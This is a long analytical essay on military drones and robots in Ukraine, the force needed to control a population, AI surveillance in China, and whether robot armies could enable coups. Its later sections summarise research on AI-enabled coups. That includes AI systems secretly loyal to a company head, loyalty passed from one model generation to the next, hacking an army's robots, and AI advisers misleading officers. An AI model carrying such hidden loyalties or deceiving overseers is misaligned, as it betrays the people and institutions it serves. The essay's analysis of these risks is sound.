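The robots failed for much the same reason that tanks now fail in Ukraine. They move slowly across open ground, and a far cheaper flying drone can destroy them. Rebels with a supply of small attack drones could try to destroy a ruler's robots the same way. But a commander with more robots can easily repeat a failed attack, because he needs only the cooperation of their operators, who are in much less danger than infantry. Infantry who have watched one hopeless assault may refuse to join the next.

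The same corps had done better a few weeks earlier, when it used robots and infantry together. In Operation Vivaldi, in September and October, it retook more than 176 square kilometres around Lyman. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive* reported that heavy drones carried attack robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. 24 Канал says that machines replaced about 6,000 infantry, apparently mostly by carrying supplies and wounded soldiers. Axe (2026), in *Armored assaults aren't dead*, thinks the robots got too much of the credit. They cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in on armoured trucks and hold the ground.

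### Fewer people at the front

"Robot army" can mean an army with no people at the front, none controlling the weapons, or none supplying, repairing and building the machines. Ukraine has made a lot of progress in moving people away from the front, but it still needs them for nearly everything else.

In some sectors, no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, according to Livingstone's *'We don't have infantry'* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, reports in *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign* (2026) that, as a result, neither army has a continuous front line any more. Small Ukrainian and Russian strongpoints are mixed together, and both sides use drones to hunt anyone who moves between them.

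If Ukraine held its whole front of roughly 1,200 kilometres that thinly, it would need fewer than 3,000 people in forward positions at any one time. Its armed forces had about 880,000 people at the start of 2025, so the front could become almost empty without the army becoming much smaller.

Ukraine still needs those few people at the front partly because drones are unreliable in bad weather. In November 2025, Russian troops near Huliaipole advanced on foot and on motorcycles when Ukrainian drones could not fly, and others used fog to enter the southern edge of Pokrovsk, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 11, 2025* (2025). Four days later, ISW (2025) concluded that such gaps in drone coverage showed Ukraine's need for traditional weapons. Ukraine also needs soldiers to stop small groups from walking between the strongpoints, because a drone can kill only the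 groups it finds.

The front is so empty partly because of machines and partly because Ukraine is short of soldiers. Livingstone reports a shortage of about 300,000 people and says many front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have. In January 2026 Fedorov said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Most of the absent soldiers have refused to go on fighting for the government without turning against it, which is defection on a very large scale. This has given a democratic government a strong reason to buy machines, and it would give a dictator the same reason.

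### Almost every drone still has a pilot

Farr, summarising Bidochko, writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator. He also cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, which makes military robots, that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. That is one executive's guess, but it fits the other evidence. For example, the robot that Ukraine landed from an unmanned boat on the Kinburn Spit in July 2026 had AI-assisted targeting, but its machine gun was still operated remotely.

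Most attack drones fly only once, and a pilot can use several in a day. If each pilot used ten a day, every day, fewer than 3,000 pilots could use ten million drones in a year. The real number of pilots is much higher, because they rest, wait for targets and lose drones to jamming. They also usually work with others who navigate or fit the explosives. Even so, piloted drones already let a fairly small group kill many people. Full autonomy would matter most when a commander wanted thousands of drones in the air at once.

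Jamming is the most immediate reason to make drones autonomous. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the pilot loses the camera picture or can no longer steer. This often happens in the last few hundred metres of the flight, when the drone is close to the enemy's jammer and flying so low that hills and buildings weaken its signal.

One way to prevent radio jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot with a long glass fibre that unwinds as it flies. Wider use of fibre reduces an army's need for autonomy. But the fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and the drone still needs a pilot.

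The other answer is software on the drone. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it across camera images and steers the drone in. The drone can then hit the target even if the link fails. A person has still chosen what to hit, so this is not yet an autonomous weapon. A software update could make it one by letting the drone search for targets itself, often with much the same hardware.

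Smith said in May 2026 that AI often picks the targets, which is hard to reconcile with the 1 per cent estimate unless he was including software that suggests targets to a pilot. Ukrainian forces certainly use AI for guidance, but there is much less evidence that they regularly let it decide whom to kill.

Ground robots need autonomy even more than flying drones do, because hills and vegetation block their signals. Early models had control ranges of 2 to 5 kilometres, but supply routes are now 15 to 20 kilometres long, so an operator may need hours of unbroken contact. Units switch between radio, Starlink satellites, fibre and flying relays. In March 2026 a robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away, and briefly lost contact after a drone hit it. Better software could let a robot drive such a route by itself without letting it decide to shoot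 anyone, and this would probably save operators more time than an autonomous gun would.

### Supply, repair and manufacture

Ground robots have mostly replaced people on the last few kilometres of the supply route. Supplies used to move from trucks to pickups to smaller vehicles, and soldiers carried them the rest of the way. Bidochko reports that robots now handle up to 90 per cent of deliveries in one Ukrainian regiment. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 300 tons of supplies in January 2026, ten times as much as in the same month of 2025, and they also do all the brigade's evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers.

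People still load, charge and repair the robots, and rebuild them for local ground, which is often rougher than the test ranges. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make ground robots, according to Farr. The robots also depend on satellites, software and spare parts. Ukrainian officials said the whole defence industry employed about 300,000 people in 2024. Many of the components come from workers in China, over whom the Ukrainian government has no power.

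Unlike soldiers, these workers can't refuse an order to shoot. They could stop work, but an army with full warehouses might not notice for weeks or months. If front-line mechanics stopped work, the effect would come much sooner, because mines, drones and rough ground constantly disable robots.

### What a soldier and a robot cost

Under rules Ukraine introduced in 2022, a soldier fighting at the front could earn about 120,000 hryvnias a month, or a little under $3,000. If the soldier died, the state owed the family 15 million hryvnias, roughly $350,000. A basic Ukrainian supply robot cost about $15,000 in 2025, though prices varied widely with size and equipment.

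These figures give a simple way to compare the two. Suppose one soldier would die over a certain number of supply runs. If robots make the same runs, the government can lose about 23 of them before they cost more than the payment to that soldier's family:

350,000 ÷ 15,000 ≈ 23

The calculation leaves out the cost of training a replacement, which would favour the robots further, and the value of the soldier's life. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre journey. At $15,000 each, the six destroyed robots cost about $90,000, roughly a quarter of the death payment.

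Attack drones are cheap too. At the rate of the first ten months, Ukraine's drones would cause about 370,000 Russian casualties in 2026. Ukraine makes about 27 drones for each of those casualties, so at $500 a drone, each casualty would cost around $13,500, less than the price of one supply robot. This estimate is very rough, because many drones only carry cameras, others hit vehicles or buildings, and it leaves out the pilots' pay.

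Robots that each need their own operator are cheaper than infantry only where infantry would suffer heavy losses. On a road under constant attack, such a robot saves money because its operator is likely to survive. On a quiet road, a soldier would probably survive too, so the army would be paying for a robot as well as a person. A ruler who wanted robots to guard thousands of quiet streets, a job closer to policing than to war, would therefore need each operator to handle many of them.

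### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have had almost no part in the war in Ukraine so far. The American start-up Foundation sent two of its Phantom humanoids there for trials in early 2026. Thousands of wheeled and tracked robots are also there, and they can carry ammunition across a field more cheaply than robots with legs.

Production of humanoid robots is also small. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, most of them Chinese. In early 2025 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would make about 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year and have about 1,000 working productively by December. In January 2026 he admitted that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk shuts down '4D chess' theory on Tesla Optimus production* (2026). Tesla then planned to start production in late July or August, with a target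 of 50,000 to 100,000 robots for the year, though Musk warned that output would be "extremely slow at first". Even 100,000 would be 1 per cent of the number of drones that Ukraine makes in a year.

Humanoids could be more useful behind the front. Workshops, vehicles and tools are designed for people, so a humanoid that could change a damaged wheel or load a drone would replace some of the people ground robots still need. It would have to work reliably in mud and cold, and somebody would have to repair it too.

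### Cheaper than infantry at any scale

Smith's threshold was an army of autonomous drones "cheaper than infantry at any scale". To meet it, a force of machines would have to take ground from a competent enemy and hold it for months, through fog and winter, without infantry. It would also have to cost less than infantry, including operators, mechanics and replacement machines, both at a single checkpoint and along a whole front.

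In Ukraine, robots have taken over some of soldiers' work. The 3rd Assault Brigade has said that one robot with a heavy machine gun held a position for 45 days in 2025, although people controlled it remotely and it had to go back for maintenance every couple of days. For supply runs under heavy fire, robots probably already pass the cost part of the test. They have not yet taken and held a long stretch of front without infantry, and the attack near Lyman suggests this is still some way off.

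Autonomy could improve much faster than the other abilities machines need to replace soldiers. Ukraine already has the factories and the drones, so software that let one person direct a hundred drones could spread through its army in months. It is reasonable to expect this within a few years, at least for attacks in open country, where almost anything that moves is an enemy. Holding towns and replacing mechanics will probably take longer, because both require machines that can do many kinds of manual work.

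A ruler who fears his own soldiers might not wait for robots to become cheaper. Governments have often paid extra for guards they trusted, and a robot that never refuses an order could seem worth twice the cost of a soldier. Such a ruler would care less about the price than about how many people must agree before a weapon fires. In Ukraine, that number is still roughly one for every drone in the air.

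## Whether machines could hold down a hostile population

In 2001, about 300 American special forces soldiers, backed by aircraft and Afghan allies, overthrew the Taliban government. By 2003, according to Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003), 15,000 American and allied soldiers were in Afghanistan to keep order, fifty times the number of special forces soldiers in the 2001 campaign. The force later peaked at more than 100,000, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

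An army has won a battle once the other side's forces are dead, captured or running away, but a ruler has to keep control for years. He has to find opponents who look like everybody else and guard places that a few people could wreck. In April 2013, for example, gunmen disabled 17 large transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and police never caught them. The ruler also has to keep water, electricity and food coming, or people with nothing left to lose will join his enemies. And he needs people to pay taxes and do their jobs when no soldier is looking.

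A camera can watch a fence all night, and an armed robot can stop people from crossing it. But most police work falls between watching and shooting. Police question people, search flats, break up fights and take suspects away alive, and the robots now fighting in Ukraine can do almost none of this. Even during a revolt, most people on a city street are bystanders, unlike those near the front. A ruler whose machines could only watch or kill would have to ignore many small acts of defiance or shoot people for them, and such shootings tend to create rebels. He would probably keep some human police until robots could make arrests.

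### Twenty for every thousand people

James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, tried to estimate from past cases how many soldiers and police it takes to control a country. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), he argued that the number depends on the size of the population and has little to do with the number of rebels, because the troops have to protect and control everybody. He therefore used the force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants. The last column below applies some of his ratios to a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States.

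| Case | Force ratio | Same ratio for 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| American constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 0.7 million |
| Ordinary American police, 1990s | 2.3 | 0.8 million |
| Punjab, India, 1990s | 5.7 | 1.9 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 2.2 million |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 | 6.8 million |
| Northern Ireland | 20 | 6.8 million |

The last two cases are the source of the well-known benchmark of 20 per thousand:

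340,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 6,800,000

The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, 750,000 in the reserves and National Guard, and 800,000 state and local police officers. Together they number 2.85 million, or 8.4 per thousand residents. That is more than India used in Punjab but less than half the benchmark, and the total includes people such as submarine crews and aircraft mechanics, who would be of little use for policing the streets.

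Machines could make up the difference quite cheaply. If an armed patrol robot cost $50,000, more than three times the price of a basic Ukrainian supply robot, 6.8 million of them would cost $340 billion, or $1,000 per inhabitant. That is roughly a third of annual US military spending. If the robots lasted five years, they would cost $68 billion a year before repairs. Employing 6.8 million people at $100,000 a year each would cost ten times as much.

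The ruler would also need fewer robots than people, because robots can work day and night. A soldier or police officer is on duty for perhaps a quarter of the hours in a week, so 6.8 million people put about 1.7 million on duty at any one time. If robots spent a quarter of their time charging or under repair, the ruler would need

1.7 million ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.3 million robots

which would cost about $115 billion. Nobody makes ground robots in anything like these numbers yet. But American factories build about ten million cars and trucks a year, so a government that had a working design could probably get its two million robots within a few years.

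Whether this would free a ruler from relying on people depends on how many robots one person can supervise. With one operator for each robot, as in Ukraine, 1.7 million robots on duty would need 1.7 million operators at a time, or 6.8 million across all shifts, so the ruler would still rely on millions of people. If one person could supervise 20 robots, he would need 340,000 supervisors across all shifts. One mechanic for every 20 robots would add 115,000 people, for a total of about 455,000. That is still a lot of people who could refuse orders, but the ruler could pay them well and be much choosier about their loyalty than he could with 6.8 million.

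These figures treat one robot on duty as equal to one soldier on duty, which is reasonable for guarding a gate but not for searching a house. They also depend on a weak benchmark, because Quinlivan offered his cases as illustrations and the ratios change a lot depending on who is counted. Counting Malaya's Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active, would raise its ratio to nearly 60 per thousand. Northern Ireland had 20 per thousand for more than 25 years, so that ratio did not bring quick success there.

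American officials used the ratio of 20 troops per thousand inhabitants anyway. In 2003 Quinlivan calculated that Iraq, with 25 million people, would need 500,000 foreign troops. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), the Army's chief of staff told Congress that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and the deputy defence secretary called this "wildly off the mark". After the occupation went badly, the Army and Marine Corps put the ratio into their 2006 manual as the usual minimum. A joint manual left it out in 2009, and by 2014 the revised manuals did not mention troop ratios.

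In *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016), the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical data on combat, compared seven statistical studies of whether larger forces do better against insurgents. It concluded that larger forces generally went with success, but that only one of the seven studies supported a countrywide ratio without qualification. Two found a clear link when they counted only the area where the fighting was. Researchers also disagreed about who had won. When one team checked how five datasets scored the same 36 conflicts, all five agreed on only 11.

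The link with the local ratio would help a ruler who faced a revolt in one region, but not one who faced revolts everywhere at once. If a tenth of the population lived in that region, he would need 680,000 soldiers and police under the benchmark, or about 230,000 robots. He could also leave the robots there for years. Quinlivan worried that foreign operations wear out an army quickly, because with a fifth of the force away on six-month tours, each soldier gets only two years between tours.

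### Watching instead of patrolling

Governments used to need many people just to watch everyone else. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or about 17 for every thousand people. Software can now do much of this work by recognising faces, following cars and reading messages, without the reluctance a person might feel about reporting a neighbour.

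If surveillance could show a ruler who the rebels were, he could match his forces to their number instead of to the whole population. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War and found that the side fighting the rebels nearly always won when it had more than ten troops for each rebel. At ten to one, a ruler of 340 million people would need 500,000 troops to fight 50,000 rebels. He would need 6.8 million only if 680,000 people, or one in 500, rebelled. This probably understates the difficulty, because people often don't much hate a government that faces few rebels.

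The best evidence on whether AI surveillance prevents unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. The purchase records come from a database of nearly three million government contracts.

Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the AI works, because if troubled cities buy the most AI, simply comparing cities could make AI look like a cause of unrest.

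Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police purchases of AI cannot affect. When there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder help to predict whether it will also break out in a particular city. Weather that usually goes with more unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. One extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with more cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, so the result does not simply reflect well-run cities that buy a lot of technology.

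The true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half, so the estimate of a quarter is imprecise. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott something, so this is evidence about everyday discontent, which is very different from armed revolt. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI yet. But they found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. In this respect, AI has already started to reduce the number of people a government needs.

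Researchers have since used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras in China and compared them with 136,330 protests. They too found fewer protests in cities with more facial recognition, especially where cameras were dense. They found no reliable citywide effect from cameras alone, which are not much use to the police without a way to identify the people filmed. Their result is a correlation, but it fits the earlier one.

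Democracies buy these systems too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found some of the same dangers under democratic and autocratic governments, including police use of data that other agencies had gathered and human checks that did not work in practice. In Moscow, for instance, metro passengers can pay with their faces through a system called Sfera. Police have used Sfera to identify people who took part in earlier protests against the government, according to a finding reported in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. In India, police sent vans with facial-recognition cameras to scan crowds at recent youth protests, according to HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12*, and activists have challenged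 this in court.

A protester used to be fairly safe in a large crowd. With these systems, the police can wait until the crowd has gone home and arrest people one at a time, or stop them from protesting without arresting them. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red because the customers might protest about their frozen savings. The red codes kept them off trains and out of public buildings without the need for soldiers.

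Surveillance is less useful once too many people are on the streets to punish. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns in front of some of the densest camera networks in the world. Police later traced many of the protesters, but the government dropped the policy within weeks. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, uses China to argue that autocracies do not simply gain from AI, because its effects depend on a country's institutions and civil society. The Stasi also knew a great deal about the people who marched through Leipzig, but that didn't help the government when nobody would give the order to shoot. China has far better surveillance than the Stasi had, but it still relies on human police and soldiers to act on it.

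### Mines among hostile people

One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* called legitimacy the hard part of an occupation, and the reply was that rulers will soon need less legitimacy. If a ruler's robots can secure the mines and other resources needed to make more robots, he no longer depends on other people's work and can do without popular support.

The commenter answered that no number of robots could secure a mine among truly hostile people unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel them all. A ruler unwilling to do that has to offer them something, because insurgents can deny him most of what an area produces. The commenter calls this a "popular and violent veto". Someone else then noted that the two sides agreed about how the situation works but disagreed about whether a ruler would really kill or expel everyone, and wrote that this willingness "looks like a crux parameter".

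Autonomous weapons would make the critic's condition easier to meet, because a massacre would no longer need thousands of willing soldiers.

The two sides are also thinking of different kinds of wealth. In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) uses mugging to explain the difference between coercion and conquest. A mugger who demands money is using coercion, which needs the victim's cooperation. If he instead knocks the victim out and goes through his pockets, that is conquest, and he can do it without the victim's help. A ruler can take a mine by conquest, but a hospital or a software company is worth very little to him unless the people in it choose to do their jobs properly.

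By this reasoning, small populations living on top of something valuable are in the most danger. The United States could run a military base on Diego Garcia, in the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, without the islanders' labour or approval. To make way for the base, Britain removed the islands' entire population, at least 1,500 people, between 1968 and 1973.

A whole industrial economy is much harder to fence off. A robot factory needs chips, motors, batteries and electricity, which come from many places along routes that rebels can cut. The United States has more than four million kilometres of pipelines, most of them local gas mains. If all 2.3 million patrol robots were spaced evenly along them, they would be nearly two kilometres apart.

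Legitimacy also reduces the number of troops a ruler needs. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* reports that armies fighting abroad needed fewer troops per inhabitant when they tried to win people over than when they coerced them. An article published by the U.S. Army adds that a force can be smaller when more of its members are local. Robots would have no local knowledge of their own, although surveillance might supply some.

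The critic is right that a hated ruler needs more force, but "no amount of robots" goes too far. Past occupiers ran short of soldiers, money and patience, and cheap robots would ease all of these shortages. If hatred tripled the benchmark to 60 per thousand, the ruler would need about 6.8 million robots on the earlier assumptions, at a cost of $340 billion. A rich government could afford that. But it could not easily buy good work from people who hate it, so the critic's argument holds for a ruler who still needs that work.

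The critic also thinks governments lose this kind of fight 5 to 20 per cent of the time. That is only a guess, but it would explain why rulers often make concessions even when they would probably win, since losing may get them killed. Another participant objects that states no longer need to occupy anyone, because they can destroy an enemy's factories and air defences with missiles and then leave. That may be true of wars between countries, but a ruler fighting his own population can't leave afterwards.

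### Rebels with drones

Rebels can buy machines too. At the prices used so far, a $500 attack drone can destroy a $50,000 patrol robot. Even if each robot took ten drones to destroy, the rebels would spend only a tenth of what the ruler lost. Destroying all 2.3 million robots at that rate would take 23 million drones, more than two years of Ukraine's production. Ukraine makes its drones with a government's budget, foreign money and Chinese parts, while rebels would have to hide their workshops from the ruler's cameras. But the rebels would not have to destroy every robot, because they could concentrate on a few places at a time while the ruler had to defend every place they might attack.

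Myanmar's civil war shows how the advantage can move back and forth. In late 2023 rebel groups used converted commercial drones to bomb army posts, and they captured many of the posts. The army adapted more slowly, but the government could buy more equipment than the rebels could. The army acquired many drones and jammers, largely from China, and by late 2025 it had retaken several towns.

A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* asks whether the dominant military force will be an AI executive or a young engineer with a drone. If it is the engineer, the commenter expects the strongest countries to be those that can inspire a large class of skilled young people to fight for them. If it is the executive, power would belong to at most a few hundred technology leaders and the thousands of exceptional engineers who work for them, and everyone else would be useful for legitimacy at best.

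Autonomy probably favours the executive, because pilots' skill would matter little and the side with more drones would have a large advantage. Rebels could copy the software, perhaps within days, but they could not replicate the battery plants and other factories needed to build drones in large numbers. They would also have much less computing power for coordinating thousands of drones or searching a country's camera footage.

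Individuals might still be able to kill a ruler. An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, describes how insect-sized lethal robots could let people attack each other from great distances with little accountability. Even people with private armies would be vulnerable. But these weapons would not let rebels govern a city or protect it from the ruler's successor, so they might more often frighten rulers than free the population.

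Hacking could do more damage to a robot army than drones could. Two million robots running the same software might share a flaw that would stop them all at once, which is not true of human soldiers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that individual hackers and saboteurs may still be able to disrupt large systems when rulers can ignore mass protests. One reply is that they would be powerless against security run by a superhuman AI, and the paper accepts that defenders may turn out to have the advantage, at least in military systems.

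### Attacks on people instead of robots

Rebels who cannot win by destroying robots may look for something else to attack. Gartzke argues that war settles disputes because both sides lose things they value until one has had enough. If one army consists of machines, destroying them costs its owner money, and he can build more. His opponents can then give up or hurt him in some other way, so Gartzke expects attacks to shift from the battlefield to leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians. His example is Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Clinton to withdraw.

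Britain and the United States entered the Second World War planning to bomb military targets precisely, but their crews could hardly ever hit them, and both countries ended up bombing cities. He thinks the side with the robots may do the same when its opponents refuse to accept defeat.

Gartzke writes mostly about wars between countries or against distant insurgents, and few wars have yet tested his theory. If it also applies inside a country, the obvious targets would be the owners of the robots, the 455,000 supervisors and mechanics, and their families. Killing a skilled mechanic would harm a robot army more than destroying one robot, and it might frighten other mechanics into quitting. The ruler could move all these people into guarded compounds, but guarding the compounds would leave fewer robots for the streets.

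The Somali example is a poor guide to how a ruler would act at home, though. Clinton could withdraw the troops and lose very little, while a ruler who gives up at home may lose everything, so the same 18 deaths might lead him to take revenge. Robots would make revenge easier and remove the risk that soldiers would refuse to carry it out. Rebels who attacked civilians could also lose public support, much as Chenoweth and Stephan argue that violence discourages people from joining a movement.

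Gartzke thinks cheap ground robots could patrol occupied territory and make conquest attractive again. He believes the cost of labour helped to end colonial rule, because suppressing people took a lot of soldiers and "heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control". He adds that a government that can cheaply control people abroad can also do it at home, so robots may give elites a way to overrule the majority.

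In *Democracy and Robots*, a set of slides on the same theme, Gartzke makes one exception for knowledge economies, which he says governments cannot coerce and have to motivate with rewards. Coercion has sometimes worked, though. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber while he was a prisoner of Stalin's government. But the government freed him in 1941 and later gave him several of its highest prizes. A ruler with a robot army would probably have to treat his best engineers at least as well.

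## Who would command the machines: owners, presidents or generals

The 2.3 million patrol robots that might control a country the size of the United States would cost about $115 billion, and a few people are already worth more than that. Running the robots would be harder to afford. Replacing them every five years would cost $23 billion a year, and paying 455,000 supervisors and mechanics $100,000 each would cost another $46 billion a year. At that rate, a fortune of $300 billion would last a little over four years. The US government spends about $1 trillion a year on its military and can raise that money each year through taxes. A private ruler would soon have to collect taxes too, or own most of the economy.

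An owner would also have to acquire the weapons. American civilians cannot legally buy a machine gun made after May 1986 or fly an armed drone without federal permission, and all fifty states restrict private military units. An owner with more firepower than the police could ignore these laws, but the laws make it hard to acquire that much unnoticed.

### Private armies before robots

In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax and offered the Roman Empire to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus, a very rich senator, won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. But generals on the frontiers had far more soldiers than the Guard. One of them, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome, and Julianus was killed after 66 days as emperor.

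The East India Company lasted much longer. Around 1800 it had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, and it ruled much of India for its shareholders. But it traded under a charter from Parliament, which rescued it with a loan in 1773 and put it under a government board in 1784. After many of its Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857, Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown. Robot soldiers would not have mutinied, but they could not have saved the company from Parliament, because its directors lived in London. Its history suggests that owners can rule by force for a long time if a stronger government lets them.

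Yevgeny Prigozhin, the owner of Russia's Wagner Group, turned his private army against the defence ministry in June 2023. His men took a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove more than halfway to Moscow. Hardly any ground troops resisted them or joined them, and Prigozhin called off the march within a day. He died in a plane crash two months later. His money had come largely from the government he was threatening. Putin said the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, or $1 billion, in a year.

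In 1934 Smedley Butler, a retired Marine general, told a congressional committee that a bond salesman with wealthy backers had asked him to lead 500,000 veterans to Washington and push President Roosevelt aside. The committee concluded that people had discussed such a plan, though historians doubt that it got much further than talk. The backers needed the cooperation of Butler and the veterans, and Butler reported the plan to Congress instead. If the backers had had a robot army, they would not have needed that cooperation.

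### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could seize power without winning over people like Butler. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers. AI was far less capable than this when they wrote, but they thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

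The first worry is that military robots could be loyal to a single leader, perhaps quite openly. A president could insist that they obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided what they should do if he gave illegal orders. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders even though nobody had designed them for a coup.

A system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the army that bought it while working for someone else. The head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. His AI workforce could build the loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation could pass it on until it reached military systems. In 2025 this was very hard to do in secret, because models could hide their aims only crudely and making one that did so took a lot of work by people who might reveal the plan. The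 researchers expect this protection to weaken once AI does most AI research, because few human developers would be left to notice. Outside inspectors might also have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting.

A few people might also have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Rising costs may leave only a handful of companies able to build it, and the heads of those companies could keep its most dangerous abilities to themselves, citing security. One leader might then have millions of AI systems working on weapons or political strategy while legislators, judges and rival companies had nothing comparable.

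Forethought's researchers describe four routes to a coup with military machines, and they also consider how AI could help with more traditional kinds.

| Route | What has to exist first | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that openly obey one leader | An army with many autonomous weapons | A head of state or senior general |
| Robots with a hidden loyalty | Such an army, and AI that outsiders cannot check properly | The head of an AI company |
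| Hacking the army's robots | Such an army, and far better hacking than its defenders can stop | Whoever has exclusive access to the strongest AI |
| Building a new force quickly | AI and robots that can design and make weapons with few workers | The head of an AI company, or a head of state |
| A traditional coup or gradual power grab | Much better AI for strategy and propaganda than opponents have | A head of state or group of officers |

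No country yet has the robot army that most of these routes require, and even in Ukraine people still pilot almost every drone. But a gradual power grab needs no robots. For example, a president could replace the staff of an electoral commission with loyal AI, which would remove the officials who might refuse to falsify a result.

### A few battalions

A coup might succeed long before robots had replaced the whole army. Forethought's researchers point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so three battalions of 800 would have 2,400. At $50,000 each, that many robots would cost $120 million, which is about a thousandth of the price of the patrol force and which plenty of rich people could afford.

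Keeping everybody else out is much harder. On 23 February 1981 Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards took Spain's parliament hostage, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos went on television in uniform that night to oppose the coup. Most commanders stayed loyal, and Tejero surrendered the next day.

Because soldiers want to be on the winning side, coup plotters try to look as if they have already won. AI could help them do this. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, for instance, plotters who controlled it could use it to tell them all that the coup had broad support.

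But robots might be worse than human battalions at holding a capital against other forces. Soldiers often stand aside in a coup because they do not want to kill fellow soldiers, and they would probably be much more willing to destroy robots. Any autonomous weapons the government still controlled could attack immediately. So past coups are good evidence that a small force can take a capital, but weaker evidence that a small force of robots could hold it.

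### Could an owner do it?

Most kinds of wealth would be little use for any of these routes. Someone who owns supermarkets or office blocks has no way to influence what an army's robots do. The realistic candidates are the people who run leading AI companies and robot manufacturers. There are perhaps a few dozen of them in the world, and some own only a small part of the company they run. If one of them succeeded, that person would rule other wealthy people as well as everyone else.

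Hidden loyalty would suit such a person well, because the state would pay for the army. But the state would have to buy his systems, and the loyalty would have to stay secret until he used it. Building a new force himself would not require the state's cooperation. In Forethought's example, a company automates its AI research and then the rest of its work, until it has no human employees. It brings in trillions of dollars and builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones to attack military and political leaders. He then declares himself acting head of state.

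The authorities can normally find a private army and shut it down, but under this plan only factories would exist until the last moment. Those factories would be among the largest in the world, though, and officials would have plenty of time to ask what else they could make. Forethought's researchers want governments to ask that question and to supervise any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons, whatever it was built for.

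The company would also need chips, minerals and electricity from outside, and probably Chinese batteries and motors. A suspicious government could stop shipments at the border or cut off the power. The company could prepare by stockpiling parts and building its own power stations, but that would give the government further warning.

Police can also arrest a chief executive. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia in October 2003, when armed agents arrested him on his plane at a Siberian airport. He spent ten years in prison, and a state company ended up with most of his oil business. In 2020 the Chinese entrepreneur Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, and less than two weeks later they stopped his company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. The government in Forethought's scenario starts with a monopoly case, which is one of the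 slowest steps it could take.

Rival companies would have good reason to help the government, since a successful usurper could take their property. They could do little if the usurper had a near monopoly on advanced AI, as Forethought's example assumes, but in late 2026 several companies have models of roughly similar ability.

A company could overcome all these obstacles if it went from ordinary business to military superiority within a few months, because it might then attack with drones while officials were still preparing their court case. An owner would therefore need an enormous technical lead and a slow government, neither of which a president would need to take power with the state's own robots.

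### Musk's "robot army"

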